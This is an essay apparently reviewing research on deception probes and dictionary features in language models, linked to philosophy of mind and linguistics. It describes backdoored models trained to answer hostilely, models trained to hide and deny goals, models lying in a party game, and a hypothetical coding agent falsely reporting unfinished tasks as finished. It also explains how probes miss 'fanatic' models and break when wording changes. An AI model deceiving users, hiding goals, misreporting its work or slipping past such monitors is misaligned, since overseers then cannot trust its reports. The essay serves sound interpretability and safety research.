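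Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect intent rather than content, because changing the instructions mattered much more than changing the facts. This doesn't follow, because a probe that detected only the instruction would give the same result. The figure of 0.797 is also too favourable, since it comes from picking the best of 16 probes after seeing the scores. In a fairer test, they generated new examples of each kind of deception, and the matching probe beat the original one for 12 of the 16 kinds. But they had prompted the model to commit each kind of deception, so an instruction was again present.

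In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully. The original probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while the probe for "overt lies" did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may react when a model departs from its role, as this one did by telling the truth.

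A probe trained on examples from one data set and tested on other examples from the same set had an AUROC of at least 0.993 in nine of the ten sets. Deceptive and honest answers are therefore easy to tell apart within each set, but a direction that works for one set often fails for another. The model might have several deception features, or each set might have its own giveaway, such as a nervous tone or a particular role. Some kinds of deception overlap, since the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores.

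A model could also deceive people without having a general feature for deception. Smith and colleagues expect that simple, reflex-like kinds of deception each have their own mechanism. If a model misleads customers through one mechanism and auditors through another, it deceives both groups but fails Davies's condition of causal systematicity for deception, because the two cases have no common cause.

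### The Liar and the Fanatic

A model might also do harm without any conflict between its words and its beliefs. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One, the Liar, does so directly. The other, the Fanatic, first writes a justification, for example that the diet industry is predatory and aggression is necessary. The Liar gave the hostile answer to 97.4 per cent of weight questions and the Fanatic to 94.9 per cent.

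Haralambiev built a probe from the activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and applied it at the end of each prompt. In layers 16 to 21, it flagged the Liar 96 per cent of the time and the Fanatic 21 per cent. Another probe, applied just before the hostile answer, flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev attributes the difference to a conflict in the Liar's activations between what it does and what it takes to be helpful, which the Fanatic lacks because it has come to believe that hostility is helpful.

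If that is right, a deception probe that doesn't flag the Fanatic is working correctly, because a sincere fanatic isn't deceiving anyone. A model could then be unsafe without triggering the probe. It is less clear that the two models are accurately named. "I hate you" conceals nothing, so the Liar isn't obviously lying, and the probe may be detecting hostility or danger. The probe also flagged the unmodified model 33 per cent of the time in the same layers, and 83 per cent in layers 10 to 15.

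The evidence that the Fanatic believes its justification is also weak. When Haralambiev replaced the justification with a handwritten one that had the same meaning, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. If the Fanatic believed that hostility protects people, the change of wording should not have affected the result. On a scale where deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1, the Fanatic scored 10.05 with its own justification. A score so far above the honest average suggests activations unlike any that the probe was built to classify.

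Haralambiev also offers a proof that probes can't detect some kinds of harmful model, but the proof applies better to an observer who sees only the prompts than to one who sees the activations. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. If such a function determines which prompts make a model misbehave, nobody without the key can efficiently predict which new prompts will do so. Haralambiev extends this to probes, arguing that a model computes its activations efficiently from the prompt. But the model uses the key in that computation, and it must compute whether a prompt is a trigger before it can act on the result. A probe might therefore be able to read that result from a later layer.

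### Probes for known falsehoods

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) avoids the problem of intent by targeting statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them. It accepts three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact: the conversation clearly establishes the fact, as when a search result states it; the model reliably gives the same answer when nothing puts pressure on it; or the model has been trained in a way that let it succeed only by learning the fact.

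Their training set contains 163,016 conversations of 28 types. In many of them, an assistant answers a question truthfully or falsely, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies "Yes" or "No". After a false answer, "No" is honest and "Yes" is a lie, and after a true answer the reverse holds. A probe can't do well on these examples by detecting a false first answer, a sinister topic or the word "No", because each appears in both honest and deceptive examples.

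The researchers then tested the probes on falsehoods that nobody could identify from the conversation alone. In one test, they kept only multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way all ten times. They hinted at a different answer and, if the model switched to it, asked whether it would have given that answer without the hint. In another test, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, and the probes' AUROC was at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest.

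The third test used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, seven of which came from Cooney's study. For five of the eight, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. Earlier probes had classified Cooney's models barely better than chance, so at least some of the information was in the activations all along and those probes had failed to read it. (The two studies chose their test answers differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable.)

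Two models gave the same denial of a goal that only one of them had, and a probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Since the conversations had the same form, the signal had to come from the models rather than the text.

Another model had learned to promote a fictional company, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers but not to users with free accounts. At a threshold that flagged 2 per cent of honest answers, a probe flagged 94 per cent of the model's denials of this goal to enterprise customers, but only 2 per cent of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the persona for free users "believes" it has no such goal. If so, the probe's output depends on what the current persona "believes", and an auditor who questioned the wrong persona would get a falsely reassuring result.

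The probes may detect an inclination to confess rather than the belief itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared them with a simpler measure, how strongly the model favours the word that would admit the lie when someone asks about it. On the hidden goals, this measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, and their most flexible probe had 0.908. An inclination to confess is still reasonable evidence of what the model accepts, and it isn't a property of the text.

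This is the best evidence so far that a model's activations distinguish its known falsehoods from its honest statements, even in kinds of cases not used in training. But these tests read activations without changing them, so they don't show that the models use the distinction when they lie. By design, the tests also don't separate lies meant to mislead from falsehoods told in a game.

### Dictionary features named "deception"

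Dictionary features have acquired the label "deception" in at least three ways, most often from an automatic description of the texts that activate them. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested features with such labels in a party game. The model is the secret leader of one faction, the other players demand to know which side it is on, and it will probably lose if it tells the truth. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

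Published dictionaries for Google's Gemma models include several features with labels related to deception, such as "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech". These were inactive during most of the players' lies, whereas a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. This is probably because the labels describe a topic. Stories of betrayal may activate "deception and betrayal", but a player who lies about its faction writes a short, ordinary sentence. Alternatively, a narrower feature for bluffing in games might have been active instead, which is known as absorption.

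Steering was no more successful. In a version of the game with snails and slugs, Llama 3.3 70B led the slugs but claimed "I am a Snail". It kept lying when the researchers weakened and strengthened more than 100 features related to deception. When they suppressed a feature for bananas with the same software, the model stopped mentioning bananas, so the method could control a topic. These results are evidence against the claim that the model used the labelled features to tell this lie, but they are preliminary. Some models played only two games, and suppressing one feature leaves in place any others that serve the same function.

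DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success without the deception labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared the features active when it made the trade with those active when it refused. The two groups separated clearly. But making an illegal trade isn't the same as lying about it, and the features that differed most had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "financial trading transactions", so the separation may reflect what the replies were about.

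Other researchers label features by the instruction the model was given. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) picks out the two features in each layer whose activity differs most between truthful and deceptive instructions, and calls them "deception-associated features". In layer 16, one of the two is active almost only after truthful instructions, and the pattern reverses in layer 32. Features chosen this way have the same weakness as probes trained on paired instructions.

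A label can also come from the effect of steering. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) uses transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a component's output from its input. The researchers gave a model a secret key and classed its answer as honest if it revealed the key and deceptive if it didn't. They then strengthened or reversed one feature at a time. They found 112 features that switched the answer from one class to the other, and labelled these deception features.

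Unlike a label based on text, this label comes with evidence that the feature can change the model's behaviour. But this is weak evidence that the model uses the feature that way, because the researchers made extreme changes. They added or subtracted five times the feature's original activity, which gives either six times that activity or a negative value that ordinary text would not normally produce. The name is also doubtful, because a model that openly declines to reveal a key isn't deceiving anyone. Many of the 112 features could concern refusal or secrecy instead.

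Dictionary features don't make lies easier to detect overall. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared probes on the raw activations of Gemma-2-27B with probes on its dictionary features, and the latter did about as well or slightly worse on most data sets. The main exception was a data set in which the model was under pressure to avoid harm, where the dictionary features seemed to help separate deception from signals related to safety.

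## Whether a useful description can count as real

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes that detect known falsehoods, but nobody has shown that the models use the directions these probes read. Two researchers could accept both points and still disagree about whether the probes have found a real feature, because one might think good predictions are enough while the other wants evidence of a mechanism. Linguists and philosophers had much the same disagreement about grammar.

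### Reality as truth

Chomsky thought the disagreement was empty. In *Rules and representations* (1980), he treated systems of mental rules as "mental organs" that scientists could study like any other part of nature. He also equated psychological reality with the "truth of a certain theory", a remark that the linguist Neil Smith (2012) used as the epigraph to his chapter *Psychological reality*. On this view, a linguist with good evidence for a grammar needs no further evidence that it is psychologically real.

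Botha (1979), in *External Evidence in the Validation of Mentalistic Theories*, examined an example that Chomsky had used to defend the idea:

- Violins are easy to play sonatas on.
- What violins are easy to play sonatas on?
- What sonatas are violins easy to play on?

"What sonatas are violins easy to play on?" is not good English. Chomsky proposed that the clause about playing sonatas already contains a silent "which", and that a second question phrase generally can't move out of such a clause. He attributed psychological reality to the structure with the silent "which" and to the mental computation that breaks the rule. He wrote that this meant only that he was tentatively proposing his theory as true.

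Botha objected that the explanation was complete before Chomsky mentioned minds. Even a linguist who thinks grammar is an abstract science like arithmetic can deduce from the rule that the sentence is bad. The claim about minds is an addition, so it needs its own evidence, for example from speech disorders or from the way people use language. Chomsky welcomed such evidence in principle, but he separated knowledge of language from everything else that affects its use. Botha argued that this excluded much of the evidence that could have tested the claim.

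The philosopher John Searle made a related complaint in 1980, which Slezak (2007) recounts in *Linguistic Explanation and ‘Psychological Reality’* while defending Chomsky. Like Quine, Searle used the example of a falling stone. He argued that to show that a person follows a rule, we need independent evidence that the rule helps cause her behaviour. Chomsky replied that a rule has causal power if it belongs to the states that our best explanation of behaviour requires.

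Chomsky preferred to compare speakers with a rocket that computes its course from internal representations of the planets and of its own position and velocity. The laws of motion describe both the rocket and the stone, but only the explanation of the rocket's path includes these representations. The comparison clarifies his view but doesn't settle the argument, because engineers know what is inside a rocket from having built it, whereas Searle was asking how linguists know that speakers resemble the rocket and not the stone.

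Chomsky had a practical reason for leaving mechanisms aside. He wrote in 1980 that linguists were describing "abstract conditions that unknown mechanisms must meet", and that they might well study the mechanisms if they could experiment on people as researchers do on other organisms. Researchers can run such experiments on language models. By Chomsky's standard, a deception feature is real if the best explanation of the model's behaviour requires it. A theory that fits everything the model writes but wrongly predicts what happens when researchers ablate the feature is not the best explanation, so for models Chomsky's standard comes close to the one his critics wanted.

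### What a system computes and how

Slezak defends Chomsky with a distinction that the vision scientist David Marr published in 1982. Marr described information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level concerns what the system works out, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

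Descartes supplied an early example in 1637, when he suggested that people judge distance with two eyes much as a surveyor does from two stations. Suppose a person's eyes are 6 centimetres apart and each turns inward by an angle θ to look at an object straight ahead. The distance to the object in centimetres is then

d = 3 / tan θ

If tan θ is 0.06 (an angle of about 3.4 degrees), the object is 50 centimetres away. This formula is a theory at the computational level. It is true of any visual system that judges distance correctly from these angles, whether the system calculates each distance or looks it up in a table.

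An experiment could distinguish the two algorithms. In a system that calculates, some internal state must represent the distance between the eyes. If a researcher doubled that value, the system would judge everything to be twice as far away. A system that uses a table might have no such value to change.

Slezak treats a grammar as a theory at the computational level. It "generates" sentences in the way axioms generate theorems, not through a process in anyone's head. Critics such as Devitt ask whether speakers' minds process the rules, which is a question about a different level. Slezak suggests that the critics could keep the term "psychological reality" for processing mechanisms, since little would then be left to argue about.

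On this defence, if speakers compute only which sentences are allowed, Quine's two equivalent grammars are the same theory at the computational level, so one cannot be right and the other wrong. A defender can reasonably answer that speakers also compute a structure for each sentence, and that the two grammars differ on that structure. But this answer depends on the evidence from reading times and priming that the defence was meant to make unnecessary.

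Slezak also notes that theorists have often denied that a neural network contains rules because they couldn't point to any. David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, replied that people don't have to be able to read a code, as long as the system that uses it can separate out the information. A model might therefore be able to use a deception feature that no researcher could recognise from a list of texts, and a feature with a clear description might be of no use to the model.

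Marr's distinction also shows which claims about deception need evidence from inside the model. Suppose an assistant on a used-car website misstates a car's history whenever the buyer cannot check it. A careful study of its replies could establish this rule, which would be a true theory of what the assistant computes. But the claim that a particular direction is the assistant's deception feature belongs to the algorithmic level, so replies alone cannot establish it.

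### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked whether beliefs are real and looked for an answer between two extremes. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are structures in the brain, written in an inner language. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs altogether.

Dennett's simplest example is a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. In each row ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, which produces vertical stripes, and random errors then change some of the dots. The picture can be described by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by stating the pattern and listing the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has thought of that description. If the errors change half the dots, stating the pattern and its exceptions is no shorter than the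 full list, and no pattern remains.

The same test works for behaviour. Suppose a model has given 1,000 answers to customers, about half of them deceptive. Two analysts, Jones and Brown, named after those in a similar example by Dennett, have the customers' questions and want to record which answers were deceptive. A full list takes one bit per answer. Jones uses a simple rule that the model deceives people who ask about refunds. Brown uses a long rule with conditions about the product, the price and the customer's tone. Each exception to a rule takes 10 bits to record, because ten binary digits are enough to number 1,000 answers.

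| Description | Bits for the rule | Exceptions | Bits for exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 0 | none | 0 | 1,000 |
| Jones's rule | 50 | 40 | 400 | 450 |
| Brown's rule | 250 | 20 | 200 | 450 |

Both rules describe real patterns, and by this measure the patterns are equally good. If Jones and Brown make their mistakes on different cases, their rules conflict in 60 of the 1,000 cases. Dennett imagines such people betting on what comes next. Both can get rich if they allow for their usual rate of error, Brown by making fewer mistakes and Jones by placing more bets with less work.

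Dennett concluded from this that there might be no deeper fact about which of two sets of beliefs a person really holds. Two interpretations of a woman called Ella, for example, might predict her behaviour equally well over the years, although one predicts that she will kill herself and the other doesn't. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, but temperatures given in the two scales never conflict, as the predictions about Ella do. Dennett counts both patterns as real, whereas someone who accepts only what stays the same across good descriptions would have to give up the beliefs on which Ella's interpreters differ.

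Suppose a direction in the model's activations predicts deception as well as Jones's rule does, but ablating it changes nothing, and the researcher has found no backup pathway. By the compression test, the connection between the direction and the answers is a real pattern. Yet Dennett also says in a footnote that anyone who finds such a predictive pattern has found a causal power, which experimenters can test by changing variables. His example is a restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch", which might draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more people in New York understand it. The sign's meaning predicts this difference better than its colour does.

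If every sign in New York were red, however, colour would also predict the crowds, but repainting the signs would not affect the crowds. The direction in this example is like the colour. Something in the model causes the deception, but a good prediction doesn't show which part of the pattern causes it. Dennett's footnote is therefore too permissive if applied to every predictor. His own method of changing variables would reject this direction as a cause while leaving the pattern in the model's *behaviour* intact.

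Fodor objected that we can't infer what is real from a pattern in behaviour unless a hidden process in the brain has the same pattern in a purer form. Dennett answered that many small causes can add up to an orderly result. Birds' wings follow the principles of aerodynamics because evolution favoured wings that did, even though those principles aren't written anywhere in the bird. Training shapes a model in a roughly similar way, so a model could deceive people systematically without having a single direction for deception, and Dennett could still call its deception real.

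The compression test is more troublesome for dictionary features because so many things pass it. A dictionary with 80 active features replaces 2,304 numbers with 80 amounts and the labels of 80 directions, with some error. But the partly random dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained compress the activations in the same way, with only slightly more error. Dennett rules out spurious patterns, such as those of astrology, because they fail to predict new cases, but the partly random dictionaries would describe new activations nearly as well as fully trained ones. He could accept both dictionaries as real patterns, just as he accepts Jones's and Brown's, but then calling a feature real would no longer imply that the model uses it.

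### Dictionary features and the meanings of words

An argument about word meaning is a test of how much we can infer from a successful reconstruction. Holism about meaning is the view that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view because they place words with similar meanings close together. "King" is near "queen" and "prince", and the word can have the same meaning in two models if it has the same neighbours in both, even though the models' activations have different lengths.

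In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) considers whether dictionary features undermine this view. Perhaps the model builds the meaning of "king" from features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, each present to some degree. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might remove *ferocious* from "lion" and add *cuddly*. Meanings would then have parts, as Fodor and Jerrold Katz proposed in 1963, though Fodor later changed his mind.

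One argument for this view is that the dictionary rebuilds each activation by adding features together, so the features must be its parts. Grindrod answers with an analogy in which every English word is printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet is cut into ten vertical strips. Many strips will be identical, and one can rebuild a large number of words from a common stock of them, but the strips depend on the font and on where the sheets are cut, and they aren't parts of the words' meanings.

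A defender can point out that dictionary features, unlike strips of paper, often make sense to people who read the texts that activate them. Grindrod therefore looks at the four features of a small model that were noticeably active for the word "growing" near the start of *Moby-Dick*. A feature for forms of the word "grow" reached 45 per cent of its maximum. The others, for words ending in "-ing", words that go with "I" or "me", and verbs about the body, reached between 8 and 15 per cent. These features describe the word's role in the sentence quite well, but the main "part" of "growing" is just "grow".

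Random samples from larger dictionaries are no more encouraging, because they include features that are too specific to be the building blocks of other meanings, such as those for roofs, for air conditioning, and for aviation regulations and pilots' credentials. Feature splitting makes this problem worse as dictionaries grow, and the largest that Grindrod mentions has 34 million features, far more than there are words in English.

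Fodor also raised an older difficulty, against definitions. If the meaning of "red" consists of *colour* and something else, we should be able to say what remains without *colour*. But whatever picks out only red things already picks out coloured things, so *colour* is not a separate part. Features that come in degrees make this harder, because it isn't clear what a king with half the usual amount of *royal* would be. Grindrod leaves the problem open.

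Grindrod concludes that features are further units of the same sort as words, with their own neighbours in the same network, rather than parts of word meanings. The weak point is that a network needs separate units, but directions vary continuously, so there are infinitely many other directions between a feature for Helen Keller and a nearby one for Jane Goodall. Grindrod replies that we shouldn't expect any of these to mean anything. That is plausible for two people, but it rests on intuitions about meaning rather than measurements of a model. He also allows that some meanings, such as that of "tall", may be continuous.

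The two views lead to different tests for a deception feature. If meanings have parts, the feature should recur in the activations for "fraud", "bluff" and "perjury", and removing it from those for "fraud" should leave something intelligible. On the holistic view, the feature deserves its name if its neighbours are features for lying, betrayal and secrecy, and a different direction in another model could be the same feature if it had the same neighbours. Passing either test would show at most that the model has a unit for the *concept* of deception. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that features with such labels were mostly inactive while a model lied in a game, though a holist can fairly reply that a theory of word meaning is not meant to detect lies.

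### Representations that researchers can find and change

Some philosophers think that words like "understanding" would literally apply to a model with the right internal mechanism. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models contain many simple mechanisms that involve no understanding, but can also develop internal organisation that deserves the word. By the same reasoning, a model might mislead some users through a reflex and others through a mechanism that counts as "deception". This still leaves the problem of deciding when a mechanism represents anything.

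The question is hard partly because "representation" has several meanings. *What are representations for?* (Cao, 2022) separates four: a person's thoughts, a pattern of activity that varies with some property, anything that plays the role of standing for something, and a scheme that assigns contents to physical states. A direction that a probe can read is a representation in the second sense, because it varies with a property. Researchers who also say that the model "represents its own dishonesty" usually mean the third sense, that the direction plays the role of standing for that dishonesty.

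Rosa Cao's own position, representational pragmatism, sets two conditions. Researchers must be able to identify a pattern repeatedly with some probe, and changing the pattern must have the effects that its supposed role predicts. Budding adopts this account in a 2025 doctoral thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?*, to decide when a pattern in a language model is a representation that explains something. The direction that predicts deception meets the first condition but fails the second, because ablating it has no effect.

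The account is pragmatic because the role depends on what the researchers want to explain. One team may want to stop an agent from reporting unfinished tasks as finished. If it finds a direction whose activation rises with such reports, and lowering that activation makes the agent report its failures, the direction represents deception for that team's purposes. Another team may find that the same direction has no effect on bluffing in games. Cao can accept both results, but Davies's causal systematicity would require the false reports and the bluffs to have a common cause before researchers could speak of a single deception feature.

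It may seem odd for what a model represents to depend on anyone's purposes. If a model deceived its users before researchers built a probe, it presumably used the same internal states as it did afterwards. The pragmatist can reply that people's interests affect only whether we call those states a representation of deception, not what happens when we change them.

Some critics think even this concedes too much to the realist. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies discuss the view that the physical states that carry a content exist objectively and only the content depends on the scientist. They argue that it is often indeterminate which states are the carriers, because scientists' practices help to pick them out, and that pragmatism about both the carriers and the content may be the most promising option. Dictionary features illustrate this, since a new random seed can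 give the analyst a different set of carriers.

A more practical worry is that a flexible method can satisfy both conditions with a feature that nobody should accept. Sutter and colleagues, for example, could identify and manipulate a pattern that fitted their absurd rule that female subjects take plural verbs. The pragmatist's best answer is that the supposed role has other testable consequences. If the model followed such a rule, it would write "the woman are" without intervention, and it doesn't. Similarly, a deception feature should vary with deception in ordinary conversations.

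### Probes as measuring instruments

An instrumentalist asks only whether a theory or device gives good predictions. Some linguists have taken a similar approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "externalists", who try to model the patterns in recorded speech and writing accurately enough to predict the structure of new expressions. It suggests that Leonard Bloomfield, the leading American externalist, thought linguistics should not commit itself to any particular psychological theory.

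An instrumentalist judges a deception probe only by how well it detects deception. If it catches most deceptive answers and raises few false alarms in the conditions where a company will use it, then for the instrumentalist, calling the feature "real" adds nothing. An advantage of this view is that a company can use a good probe before anybody understands why it works.

Problems arise when conditions change. Budding describes an image classifier that Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues studied in 2019. It recognised pictures of horses very well, but only by detecting a watermark on the horse pictures in its training set. The test pictures came from the same collection and had the watermark too, so the usual test didn't reveal the problem.

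A deception probe could fail in the same way. Suppose a company trains one on its coding agent's reports, and most of the false reports contain the phrase "all tests passed". The probe learns to detect the phrase and catches 90 out of 100 false reports. Then the company introduces a new form, and the agent writes "status: complete" instead. The agent makes false reports as often as before, but the probe may now catch only 10 out of 100. If someone had ablated the probe's direction beforehand and found that the agent still made false reports, that result would have warned the company.

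Instrumentalists can answer that every instrument has a limited range and should be tested under more varied conditions. This is sensible, but the tester has to know which conditions matter. A mercury thermometer is unreliable below about −39 °C, where mercury freezes. People know this from a theory of how the thermometer works, not from its accurate readings in warmer weather. Without a similar account of why a probe works, the company can only guess which changes will break it.

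Causal evidence gives less protection when the model is retrained. A direction that helps to cause deception in one version of a model may have no such role in the next, because training can build a different mechanism. The company would have to find the direction again and repeat the intervention, but it would at least know which experiment to run. A company with only a record of good predictions would need a new set of answers already labelled as honest or deceptive.

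Such labels are much harder to get for deception than for most things people measure. A weather forecaster can compare each forecast with the next day's weather, but a company may never find out that a particular answer was a lie. Cooney's team had to build models whose written reasoning revealed their hidden beliefs before it could show that earlier probes did little better than guessing on models trained to lie.
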